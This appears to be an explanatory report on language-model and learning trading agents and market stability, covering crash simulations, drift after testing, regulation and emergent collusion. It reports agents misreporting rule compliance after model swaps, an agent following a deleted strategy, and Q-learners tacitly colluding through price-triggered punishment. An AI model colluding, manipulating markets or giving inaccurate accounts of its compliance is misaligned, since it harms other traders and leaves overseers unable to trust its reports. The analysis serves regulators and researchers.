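### Remedies that work on the rules

Kohli then tried changes to the agents, using the same simulated clients and market events each time.

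| Change | Effect on the tail fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable effect |
| More personal views (*h* = 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Random noise added to views | Up to 12% larger |
| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Limit on participation | 35% smaller |
| Spread sales, varied settings and the limit together | 63% smaller |
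| All three, plus ten providers and more personal views (*h* = 0.6) | 62% smaller |

Varied settings give clients different volatility targets, drawdown triggers and speeds at which the volatility estimate reacts. The participation limit holds agents' combined trading to 10% of a day's volume once it passes 20%. On its own, the limit took effect on 15% of days, which is a lot of interference with ordinary trading. Alongside the other two remedies, it took effect on 0.7% of days, because agents rarely rushed to trade together.

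The best remedy depended on the trading rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings between agents reduced the tail fall by 65%, and spreading sales reduced it by 19%. With drawdown cuts, spreading sales reduced it by 34%, but varying the settings had no clear effect, probably because clients who hold different proportions of shares already reach the trigger at different times.

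The combined remedy cut the tail fall by 59% to 70% under 14 sets of assumptions and had no measurable cost for clients. Adding noise cost clients up to 2.3 percentage points of risk-adjusted return a year, because agents kept trading on the noise.

These results also suggest that a regulator should monitor how much the agents' total net trading fluctuates, along with the market's volatility and the price impact of orders. Kohli generated 240 markets with random settings and used the first half of each to predict the tail fall in the second. An index based on these three measures explained 56% of the variation, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and provider concentration explained none. Nobody yet publishes the agents' total net trading, but because it is a sum, platforms could report it jointly with a little random noise added to protect clients' privacy.

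### Which results come from the assumptions?

Several of these results follow almost directly from how Kohli built the model. The tail fall grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market because the model uses a square-root rule for price impact, in which selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as much. Traders have found such a rule for large orders in ordinary markets. The rule also explains why the model has no tipping point beyond which selling runs out of control, since each additional sale lowers the price less than the one before.

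That may not hold in a panic. In one variation, Kohli let price impact rise further as the market became turbulent, to imitate buyers leaving. One of three simulated markets then collapsed completely, although all three survived with the combined remedies. Buyers did leave in 1987 and 2010, so the standard model may underestimate the worst cases.

The model's most surprising result, that provider concentration doesn't matter for market-wide falls, depends on what the agents form views about. In the model, their views seldom turn against all 20 shares at once in ordinary periods. Real language models may well form a common view of the whole market, for example that a war or a rise in interest rates makes shares too risky. The numbers of agents with volatility targets and drawdown cuts are also assumptions. If customers rarely turn these rules on, the main source of selling in the model mostly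 disappears.

The model also omits agents like Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek traders, which sold into a falling market without any written risk rule. A platform could vary every client's risk settings and still have thousands of agents that sell at the same time.

Kohli's clients also invest only their own money. In the simulated Bitcoin market of Pham and colleagues, reducing traders' borrowing prevented crashes much more effectively than making their trading less one-sided. This fits the suspected cause of the 2007 losses, a demand from a lender, and suggests that similar opinions become more dangerous when traders act on them with borrowed money.

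### An error that reaches every agent

Kohli's model does allow for a shared change of opinion about the whole market. In a separate test, a false story made agents too pessimistic for five days. When it reached every provider's model, the market fell by about 1.2% with today's dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal providers. When it reached only one provider, the damage depended on that provider's size:

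| Provider with the error | Agents it serves | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consumer provider | 80% | 1.05% |
| Largest business provider | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |

More providers therefore limit the damage from a fault in one company's model, but not from a story that fools them all.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put more weight on this kind of event. They work at the Federal Reserve, and argue mathematically that risk from a shared foundation model can't be diversified away. In their model, each agent suffers its own random losses and also a common shock that hits all agents at once. In one of their examples, the shock has a 3% chance of happening and costs each agent 1 unit, and an agent's own losses average 0.15. The expected loss per agent is 0.18. In the worst 5% of cases, the average loss for a very large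 group is

0.03 / 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75.

Like the risk floor, this figure doesn't fall as more agents join. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely a common shock is.

Nagaraj and Lee disagree with Kohli less than it seems. They assume a shock that harms every agent in the same direction, as the false story did in Kohli's test, whereas in Kohli's ordinary markets one agent's purchases offset another's sales. Both accounts support limiting dependence on a single provider to contain a fault in its model. Nagaraj and Lee add that a model with more customers is a more attractive target for market manipulators, so a shock may become more likely as the model grows more popular.

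They also describe how agents on different models could move together. Suppose each agent would sell 1 unit for its own reasons, and adds a fraction *λ* of what the others sell on average. The average sale is then 1/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is 0.2 in calm markets and 0.6 in a crisis, the average rises from 1.25 to 2.5, although no agent's own reasons for selling have changed. Replacing the models wouldn't help, because the extra selling comes from agents copying each other more. Nobody has tested whether *λ* rises under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. Hansen and Lee's agents copied others more once they were told when doing so was worthwhile, so *λ* probably depends on what developers tell their agents.

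### The advantage of selling first

So far, nobody in these models has sold because they expected somebody else to sell. Suppose two investors each hold 500 shares, and the order book has offers to buy 200 at $99.90, 300 at $99.80 and 500 at $99.50. The first to sell gets an average of $99.84 a share, and the second gets $99.50. Both may believe the share is worth $100. An investor who can wait has no reason to sell, because the price should recover. But if a risk rule or a loan may force one of them to sell tomorrow, selling today, before the other does, saves 34 cents a share.

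*Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding* (2016) models asset managers' trading desks mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion. A trader who holds the same position as the crowd does best to sell along with it, while one with the opposite position can slow down and wait for a better price.

Traders who own none of the asset can also join the selling through predatory trading. They sell short before a seller whose plans they know, then buy back once that seller has pushed the price down (*A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation*, 2013). They can also help the seller by buying the asset and reselling it later. *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) describes an earlier model in which predators appear when large orders have a lasting effect on the price, and helpful buyers appear when the effect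 soon fades. Kohli's market includes neither kind of trader. Traders who could predict a volatility rule's sales might buy and soften the fall, or they might sell first, as some did in 1987.

### A game of running or staying

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model the fear of others' sales as a game in which each investor chooses to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The financial system survives unless more than a proportion *θ* of investors run. An investor who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays a cost *c* and earns *b* if the system survives.

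Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, so staying gains 6 if the system survives and loses 4 if it fails. An investor at the tipping point treats every proportion of runners from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of survival is then *θ*, and staying is worth 10*θ* − 4 on average, which is positive only if *θ* is above 0.4, or *c*/*b*. A system that could survive the loss of 30% of its investors will therefore fail because everybody runs, although it would have survived if they had stayed.

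Speed enters through the chance of getting out in time. People who try to run succeed with probability *p*, and AI investors always succeed. If a proportion *μ* of investors are AI, the tipping point becomes

*θ** = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*].

When *p* is 0.5, the share of investors who exit is 0.2 if all of them are people, 0.3 if half are AI and 0.4 if all are AI. A system that can withstand a quarter of its investors leaving is therefore safe with no AI investors but fails once half are AI. Slow exits protect the system because people are less inclined to run when they probably won't get out.

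Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI investors with more precise information would run less often when the system is sound, but more completely when it isn't. They add that if these investors all rely on the same public information, staying and running can both become self-fulfilling, so a rumour can determine which happens. They expect ordinary days to be calmer and crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Kohli's simulation gives some support to the expectation of calmer ordinary days. Agents holding 15% of the market raised yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so a regulator watching only volatility would have missed the much larger change in the tail.

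The game doesn't show how much more likely crises become, because nobody has measured *b*, *c* or *p*. Its result on speed would hold for anything that helps investors leave faster, including the index futures of 1987 and trading apps without AI. In the game, an investor who runs gets zero however many others run, while in a market a late seller gets a worse price. That omission matters most when nearly all investors are fast AI, since they can't all sell first.

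### Do language models run?

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) put language models in a similar position. Fifteen agents, none of them told to cause trouble, held deposits in a simulated bank for 12 rounds. The bank paid withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, and it could survive if enough depositors left their money in.

The bank failed in 77% of 35 runs across seven models. It failed in every run with four of the models and survived in every run with DeepSeek's agents. In a second game, where lenders to a company decided whether to renew their loans, 83% of runs failed, nearly always before the company's investments had begun to pay out.

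These rates probably exaggerate how likely the models were to withdraw. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew its action at random. If 15 agents each report 5% in every round and withdrawals are final, about seven of them will have left after 12 rounds. The experiment also had no human group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. And the incentive to run is weaker in a share market, because sellers bear part of the damage through a lower price, while a bank promises early leavers their full deposit until the money runs out.

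Letting depositors form a coalition, with binding promises to stay, cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Promises made in the first few rounds seemed to matter most. Paying depositors to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Investors in a share market usually don't make binding promises to hold their shares, so trading agents lack this reassurance.

### How much of the danger is old?

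Most of the risk of a market-wide fall that these studies can measure predates language models. Volatility targeting closely resembles portfolio insurance, and Kohli cites an estimate of up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility, nearly all of it unconnected with language models. Agents could bring such rules to many more private investors and apply them every day. On Kohli's ratios, applying them daily accounts for between a third and a half of the tail fall. Platforms could remove much of that effect by varying the settings and slowing the sales, whichever model they use.

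In 2007, the funds ranked shares similarly because they used similar data and methods. A foundation model could lead people who have never heard of such rankings to crowd into the same shares by giving them the same opinions. Few of these people currently trade with enough money to repeat the 2007 episode, and agents that invest only their clients' own money don't face a lender's demand for cash. The risk would grow if brokers let agents borrow.

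The clearest new danger is that a single fault or false story could change most agents' opinions at once, even though no rule tells them to sell. The other is that agents may sell on their own judgement as prices fall. Both have appeared only in simulations, which give different estimates of their size because they assume different markets. Both are also harder to anticipate than selling under the insurers' formula, because each model has to be tested and may still behave differently in a real crisis.

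## Will an agent behave after deployment as it did in tests?

Anyone with a portfolio insurer's formula in 1987 could run it on old prices and list the sales it would have made, and a second run would produce the same list. A firm can therefore test a fixed rule on many past markets and certify what it will do. This holds as long as the firm runs the code it tested. Knight Capital failed to do so on one of its servers.

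Besides ignoring the price impact of the program's own orders, replays of language-model agents have several other weaknesses.

### What a replay can miss

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents built on six language models by having them trade 56 large American stocks in replays of the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Two runs of the same model on the same days, differing only in the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 replay were only 8.7 points apart, so a single test run is weak evidence of how good an agent is.

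A model may also remember the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give on average. For stretches after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

This is a problem for safety tests as well as for claims about profit, because crashes are rare and people write a great deal about them. According to the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British conduct regulator, some of the ten trading firms it studied test their algorithms on historical periods of market stress. That is sensible for a fixed rule, but a language model that trades through a replay of March 2020 may hold its shares because it has read about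 the rebound, then sell in the next crash, whose ending it doesn't know. Wang also ran each period with company names, dates and price levels disguised, which should reduce the problem, though a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days is hard to disguise.

Tests of agents that read news can also mislead if they reveal headlines too early. A simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and sold them short after bad news gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date. When each headline became available only at its publication time, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Many of the headlines came out after the market closed, so the first test let the rule trade on news before it was published.

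Even a careful replay tests an agent only as it is on the day of the test. Drift is a later change in the agent's behaviour or in how well it fits the market. It can come from the agent's own learning, changes made by its model provider, the market, or other traders.

### Learning that continues after the test

Suppose a learning agent estimates that, after a 1% fall in price, it earns $20 a trade if it buys and $10 if it sells. It picks the action with the higher estimate, so it buys. After each trade, it moves its estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If buying then loses $40 twice in a row, the estimate for buying drops to $14 and then to $8.60, and the agent starts selling. In the cascade calculation, its *S* has gone from negative to positive. Such losses are most likely in a market that keeps falling, where extra selling does the most harm.

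Learners can also disturb the prices they learn from. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated learning agents in markets for ten American shares, using real holdings to estimate other investors' demand. One, two or five learners together had wealth equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of a share's total market value. Each period, every learner chose what proportion of its money to put into the share, and its purchases raised the price. During training, they tried random proportions. The researchers compared the learners with ideal traders who knew exactly how prices formed.

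The learners correctly bought more when public information pointed to a higher return, and held back more when they were large enough to move the price. A single learner with 1% earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the ideal trader. Five learners with 10% between them lost about 1.8% per period, while the ideal traders would have gained about 1.2%.

Part of the trouble was noise from the learners' own experiments. When five learners trade at random, none can separate its own effect on the price from the others'. Gufler and colleagues trained one learner alongside ideal traders and another alongside learners who were also experimenting, then tested both against the same opponents. With five traders and 10% of the market, the learner trained alongside ideal traders earned 2.8% more. When the quieter training partners were instead learners that had stopped experimenting, the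 gain closed only about 1 percentage point of a 3-point shortfall. Most of the rest came from the difficulty of learning the best response.

Because the learners stop experimenting at deployment, each one trains among traders who act at random and then has to trade among traders who follow learned strategies, a market it has never seen. A test on fixed past prices would miss this change. The simulation probably exaggerates the noise, since few firms would let a program invest a random fraction of its money, from none to all, in a share. It also covers only single-period bets on one share.

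### A new model under an old name

A language-model agent can change even if the trading firm leaves it alone, because the provider can alter the model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

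Using a dated model version may not prevent its behavior from changing after tests. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers measured how GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced agents that adapt themselves. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same test with the same dated version gave exactly zero in all eight runs. After checking their set-up, the researchers inferred that OpenAI must have changed the model silently, but the zeros could also come from a fault that the checks missed.

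The closest case to trading involves shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran the same product-choice experiment in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash became more likely to pick products from the top row of the page. A trading agent with the same shift would buy more of whatever its screen listed first, and what screens display already influences many trades on the platforms that Barton and colleagues studied.

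Firms also replace models openly, and then usually load the old instructions and notes into the new one. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026) tested this in 5,760 runs with three open models across 12 regulated fields. Some but not all replacements significantly changed the agent's decisions under pressure. Every model's self-report showed full compliance with the rules, so asking the new agent whether it still follows them would not have revealed these changes.

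No published study seems to have measured one trading agent before and after a provider's update, but comparisons between models suggest what could happen. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4 Flash in Wang and Saxena's experiment, for instance, would turn an agent that ignores falling prices into one that often sells when prices fall. Such a change might not show up in profits. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded market situations with three models, they found no measurable difference in decision quality, even though the models differed sharply in how often they repeated the same choice.

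### A frozen agent in a different market

A firm can switch off learning and, where the provider allows it, fix the model version. The market will still change around the agent.

The agents on the second platform that Barton and colleagues analysed show how this goes wrong. Most traded with simulated money at live prices, and many positions were leveraged, meaning they were larger than the money behind them. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous day. Median leverage was five times in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile.

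At five times leverage, a price move of about 20% against a position wipes out the money behind it. In the calmest group, the typical price move was 0.31% an hour, or about 1.5% a day (0.31% × √24), so a 20% move was about 13 times the typical daily move. In the wildest group, the typical daily move was 8.6%, so a 20% move was little more than twice that. The median result was a loss of 0.11% in the calmest group and 0.98% in the wildest, and the platform forcibly closed 0.7% and 4.3% of positions respectively. An agent tested only in calm weeks would have looked fairly safe, and it would have behaved exactly the same way later, when the market was wilder.

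Returns can mislead in the same way. In Wang's replays, movements of the whole market and of broad groups of shares accounted for a median 78% of an agent's return. A portfolio split equally among the 56 shares gained 40.1% in 2020 and lost 12.4% in 2022. An agent that mostly stays invested would look skilful in 2020 and poor in 2022 even if its behaviour had not changed.

### Forecasts that partly fulfil themselves

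Other traders can also give an agent a reason to act differently. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied this by repeating a 2008 laboratory experiment with 15 language models in place of people. Six agents, each advising a pension fund, forecast the price of one asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60, the amount of cash that would also earn 3 per period. The agents know both figures, so they can work this out.

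They don't know how their forecasts determine the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05, or exactly 60. If they all forecast 100, it is 103/1.05, or about 98, so the forecast is largely self-fulfilling even though nothing about the asset has changed. The price is pulled weakly back towards 60. The average forecast has to be 102 to hold the price at 100 and 522 to hold it at 500, so a high price lasts only while the agents expect it to rise further.

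An agent earns 1,300 points for forecasting the price exactly and nothing if it misses by more than 7. An agent that forecasts a sound value of 60 earns nothing if the others push the price to 98.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Each model first played in markets made up of six copies of itself:

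| Result | Traders |
|---|---|
| Bubbles in every market | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubbles in 40% of markets | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and five open models |
| Price at or very close to 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Bubbles in five of six markets | People, in 2008 |

The average peak was about 920 with Qwen3-14B and 790 with people. Bubbles tended to come from models of middling ability, which could extrapolate a trend but didn't settle on the fundamental value. When the researchers turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode and changed nothing else, its bubbles disappeared.

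Two earlier studies, by Henning and co-authors and by Muntoni (both 2025), found that older language models formed fewer bubbles than people, and a third that year found that newer reasoning models acted on fundamentals. Ten of the 15 models in *Machine Spirits* were consistent with these findings, but five were not. The earlier studies had mostly used agents that were similar to one another.

### Identical markets with different endings

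Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. Among their own copies, two had always formed bubbles, two had never formed bubbles but had biased forecasts, and two had stayed at or near 60. They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

Bubbles formed in 52% of the runs. In 30% the price stayed close to 60, and in the remaining 18% it moved around without a bubble. In 12% of all runs, a bubble formed after a fairly calm first half, so a tester who had stopped after 25 periods would have approved those markets.

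One replay of a fixed rule shows what it does on that day's data, but an agent whose behavior varies between runs needs more testing. If a market that mixes models has a 5% chance of crashing in each run, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test runs will crash. Mixing models doesn't always make the outcome uncertain, though. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model formed a bubble in every run.

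Advanced models also changed their strategy in those lopsided markets. Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among the five Qwen agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, as they had among their own copies, but then switched to following the trend because a lone forecast of 60 would earn nothing. If five agents forecast 400 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 330, down from 384 but still far from 60.

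Gemini adapted by trying to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents in its market, but it made the market less stable, with bubbles that grew and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini mixed value and trend more cautiously. It earned only 320 points, but bubbles in its market took 9.2 periods to peak instead of 6.6.

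In tests against copies of itself, Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 every time. This was about as good a result as a firm could want, but it was a poor predictor of how the model behaved among trend followers.

Memory complicates this experiment too. Gemini sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it, and could identify the 2008 study when asked. Its perfect forecasts in markets made up of its own copies may partly reflect memory of that study. Saxena and colleagues argue that memory doesn't explain their main results, since no model could recall how high the original bubbles went and Qwen3-14B, which came closest to the human results, showed no sign of having memorized the study. A larger limitation is that the price in this market moves by about 95% of any change in the average forecast. In real markets, people who think a share is overpriced can bet against it, which should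 make such bubbles harder to sustain.

### Instructions about when to switch

If agents switch strategies, their owners might hope to control the switching with instructions. The direction of the switch matters because, in standard market models, a larger share of trend followers makes booms and busts worse, while traders who act on fundamentals steady the price.

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 agents trading five American stocks through 2024. Each agent began as either a fundamental trader, who looked at debt and cash flow, or a technical trader, who looked at past prices and volumes. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own profit, the profit the other style would have made, and how many agents used each style. It then chose whether to switch styles.

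The agents' instructions included or left out four traits from behavioural finance. Li and colleagues tested four models to see whether agents with a trait acted on it more than agents without it:

| Trait in the instructions | Expected behaviour | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the current style after losses | 4 of 4 |
| Herding | Join the more popular style | 1 of 4 |
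| Sensitivity to others' profits | Join the more profitable style | 1 of 4 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Turn to fundamentals when prices drift from value | 0 of 4 |

The two isolated successes are weak evidence because each had a 4% probability of arising by chance, and they came from twelve tests. The turn to fundamentals, the trait that would do most to steady a market, had no detectable effect in any model. The experiment used older models. It also used recorded prices that the agents couldn't move, so it shows how they responded to instructions but not how their switching would affect a market.

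An owner can probably rely more on a concrete instruction, such as "hold 30% in cash", than on a general one, such as "be wary of overpriced markets". In Wang's replays, telling an agent to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky cut its holding of shares by 30 percentage points in all six comparisons.

Deleting an instruction doesn't always stop an agent from following it. Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. The old text had apparently survived in the agent's stored notes. A test that used only the agent's current instructions would have left out those notes and could have missed this behavior.

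### What the rules on testing require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before first using it and before any "substantial update", in an environment separate from live trading. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The tests must establish that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch or update. The firm must also record every material change to the software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

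The rules were written with releases in mind and don't mention AI. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, addressed part of this gap. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's "behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture". It lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider among the changes after which firms should consider re-testing.

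ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The forecasting weight in the earlier example could also have gone from 0.3 to −0.1 in 40 nightly steps of 0.01, none of which looks important. Comparing each night's version with the last one tested, instead of with the previous night's, would catch this.

The briefing isn't binding, but its scope is broad. Under it, a program that sets the price, size or timing of an order counts as algorithmic trading even if a person approves the order, and a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it.

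British guidance is less specific. The FCA's review created no new requirements and has no section on algorithms that keep learning. It found that most of the ten firms had a written definition of a material change, and that some also checked for changes they had wrongly classed as minor. Firms that bought algorithms from other companies relied on the sellers' simulation tests. Relying on the seller's tests would be a weak safeguard for a foundation model, because its provider may never have tested it for trading.

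### Changes without a release

Testing under these rules starts when somebody changes something. The sources of drift differ in whether they produce such an event:

| Source of drift | What would prompt a new test? | What could slip through? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued learning | Retraining, on ESMA's list | An agent that learns after every trade has no separate moment of retraining |
| New model from the provider | Replacing a provider, on ESMA's list | The provider changes the model under the same name |
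| Changed market | The firm's annual review | Months of trading in conditions that the tests didn't cover |
| Response to other traders | The firm's annual review | A new strategy from unchanged software |

A silent update also prevents a firm from following the record-keeping rule, because the firm can't record who approved a change it doesn't know about. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new version, a firm should suspend the agent at once, discard the old record of normal behaviour and let the agent trade again only after it passes a new test. This would work for announced releases, but it could also take every agent on a popular model out of the market on the same day, and some of them may be buyers that others depend on.

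Private investors pose a different problem because RTS 6 places its duties on investment firms. ESMA says that when one market participant's algorithm produces an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for compliance. If supervisors applied this to brokers whose customers connect their own agents, a broker would be responsible for thousands of agents with different instructions, which customers could change at any time.

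Firms could look for silent changes by giving the agent the same set of market snapshots every day and comparing its answers. They would need many answers because the agent's choices vary anyway. If an agent normally sells in half of such cases, 27 answers will typically miss the true rate by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, and 1,000 answers will typically miss it by under 2. Snapshots would catch a change in the model, but they would probably miss a switch like Gemini 3 Flash's, which happened only after several rounds with other agents moving the price. A firm would have to run the agent many times in simulated markets with different mixtures of traders to find such a switch before deployment. After deployment, it would have to watch the agent's actual orders and rely on order limits and a kill switch if those orders changed.

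## Can profit-seeking learners discover collusion or manipulation by themselves?

A fixed rule can manipulate a market only if somebody writes the manipulation into it. The rule "sell 9% of each minute's volume" may have helped cause the 2010 flash crash, but it could never have turned into a scheme for misleading other traders. A learning agent searches for whatever earns the most profit, so it can find strategies that nobody intended, including some of the many profitable ones that regulators forbid.

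In simulations, learners have held back from competing, built price bubbles and sent misleading orders without anyone programming them to. What this means for real markets depends on how the learning works and how closely the simulations resemble them.

### How Q-learning works

Much of this research uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face (a state) and one column for each action. Every entry, or Q-value, estimates what an action will earn in that state, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. In each period the learner does four things:

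1. It observes the state, for example that good news has arrived and the last price barely moved.
2. It chooses an action. With probability *ε* it explores, which means picking an action at random. Otherwise it exploits, which means taking the action with the highest entry in the row.
3. It collects a profit or loss, *π*, and the market moves to a new state.
4. It updates the entry for the action it just took and leaves every other entry alone:

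new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (*π* + *ρ* × best value in the new state)

The learning weight *α* sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and *ρ* sets how much future profits count. In the earlier example of drift, the agent that switched from buying to selling after two losses followed this rule with *α* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.

Exploring costs money because most random actions are worse than the best known one, and it also adds the kind of noise that hampered Gufler and colleagues' learners. But a learner that stops exploring too early can get stuck with a poor strategy. Designers therefore usually start with almost pure exploration and gradually lower the exploration rate, *ε*, towards zero. In the simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), *ε* falls so slowly that a learner still explores half the time after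 seeing the same news 1.4 million times.

Bad luck and good luck have unequal effects under this rule. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average in some state, and the learner's table correctly shows 10 for it and 6 for a small order. Let *α* be 0.5 and ignore future profits. One day other traders happen to push the price the wrong way, and the large order loses 40. Its new value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15.

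The learner now prefers the small order. It updates only the value of the action it takes, so the large order's value stays at −15 until the learner picks that order at random. Once exploration has faded, that no longer happens, and the wrong value is never corrected. If the large order had instead gained 60, its value would have risen to 35. The learner would have kept choosing it, and ordinary results of 10 would have lowered the value to 22.5, then 16.25, and eventually close to 10.

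A learning weight of 0.5 is high. Dou and colleagues used 0.01, at which the loss of 40 lowers the value only to 9.5. At that weight, a single loss would have to exceed 390 to push the large order's value below the small order's, so the bias arises only in a market with a lot of noise.

### Trading less and earning more

The simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading* has two informed traders who trade a new asset each period and know what it is worth. The asset expires when the period ends. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys whenever the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders, but can't tell them apart.

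Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, good news makes it worth $112, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1. The two informed traders could end up in any of these positions:

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| They act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

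The two traders earn the most combined profit by buying 3,000 each, because smaller orders leave the price further below the true value. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3,000 earns more by buying 4,500. If both act on this incentive, they end up buying 4,000 each, where neither can gain by changing its order alone.

Dou and colleagues replaced both informed traders with Q-learners. Each learner saw the current value, the previous value and the previous price, and chose among 15 order sizes. The learners could not message each other and had no information about who else was trading. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times.

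With little noise, the learners' profits ended up about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, about 10% more than they would have earned by competing. In the example, each learner would buy 3,500 shares and earn $17,500. Average profits stayed above the competitive level at every noise level the researchers tried, though they were lowest when noise was moderate.

### Punishment in a quiet market

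When there is little noise, the price shows fairly clearly how much the informed traders bought. The learners came to use the price as a trigger, trading cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the news and aggressively after it had moved too much.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to a market in which two learners had already settled. When that order was 0.25% of a learner's usual order, the learners didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount for each size, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that. The researchers also forced one learner to trade too much for a single period. It earned more at the other's expense, and then both traded aggressively and lost money. When the researchers hid the previous price from the learners, the extra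 profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the trigger sustained the arrangement.

This pattern emerged even though nothing in the method refers to punishment and neither learner has any notion of a threat. During the early random phase, large orders earned the most because the opponent was acting at random. When both learners began choosing the orders that had earned the most, they traded aggressively against each other, and the learned values of large orders fell. They then found through occasional exploration that small orders earned more after moderate price moves. Small orders from both learners keep price moves moderate, so this habit reinforced itself. After a large price move, large orders were still the better choice, so the two habits together work like a threat.

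People have done something similar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. But the dealers could telephone one another, and regulators have usually looked for evidence of such contact because, according to Fortune (2025), they believed people can't keep prices fixed without communicating. The Q-learners coordinated through the price alone, which makes intent hard to prove.

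### Bias in a noisy market

When random orders mostly determine the price, a learner can infer little from it about what the other learner did, and the trigger stops working. After Dou and colleagues forced one learner to trade too much in a noisy market, the other lost money but did not change its behaviour. The learners still traded cautiously and earned more than competitors would. Large orders lose the most when the noise goes against them, so their estimated values are the most likely to fall too far and never recover, as in the −15 example.

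The researchers call the punishment pattern "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". More noise weakens the punishment but strengthens the bias. This makes the problem hard to fix, because a rule that limits an algorithm's memory could break up punishment schemes but make the bias worse.

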